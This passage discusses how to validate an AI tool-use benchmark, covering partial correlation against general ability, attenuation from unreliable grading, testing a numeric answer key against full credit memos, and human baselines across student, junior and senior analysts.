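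The study would also have to account for general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. Let t be the tool-use score, w the score for graded work and g a measure of general ability. The correlation between t and w that remains after removing the effect of g is:

(r_tw − r_tg × r_wg) / √[(1 − r_tg²)(1 − r_wg²)]

If t and w correlate at 0.67 and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability, the partial correlation between t and w, controlling for general ability, is only 0.08. The tool-use benchmark would then add almost nothing to what a general index already shows.

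Unreliable grading has the opposite effect and makes a real relationship look weaker. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements. If the reliability is 0.9 for the benchmark and 0.5 for the graded work, as could happen with only a few tasks per model, a perfect correlation would appear as √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67. To estimate the reliability, the researchers would need enough tasks and at least two blind expert grades for each piece of work.

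None of this would separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the subject. To do that, the researchers could set the same job in two forms, with models writing the full credit memo in some runs and returning only the debt ratio in others. If the models that get the ratio right most often also write the best memos, the short version is a useful substitute for the long one. The researchers could also count the memos that experts reject even though the ratio is right, which would measure how much a numeric answer key misses.

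Benchmark designers should also test people on the tasks, as *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) does for a benchmark of financial modelling. Its 55 participants each completed three tasks and were scored the same way as the agents. Students averaged 43.2, junior analysts 66.0 and senior analysts 88.3, while the best agent scored 53.4. The human scores rose with professional experience, as they should if the benchmark measures professional skill. A similar test of ToolComp would show whether experienced analysts do better than students on its numeric questions. If they didn't, the questions would probably be measuring something other than analytical skill, such as persistence in searching.
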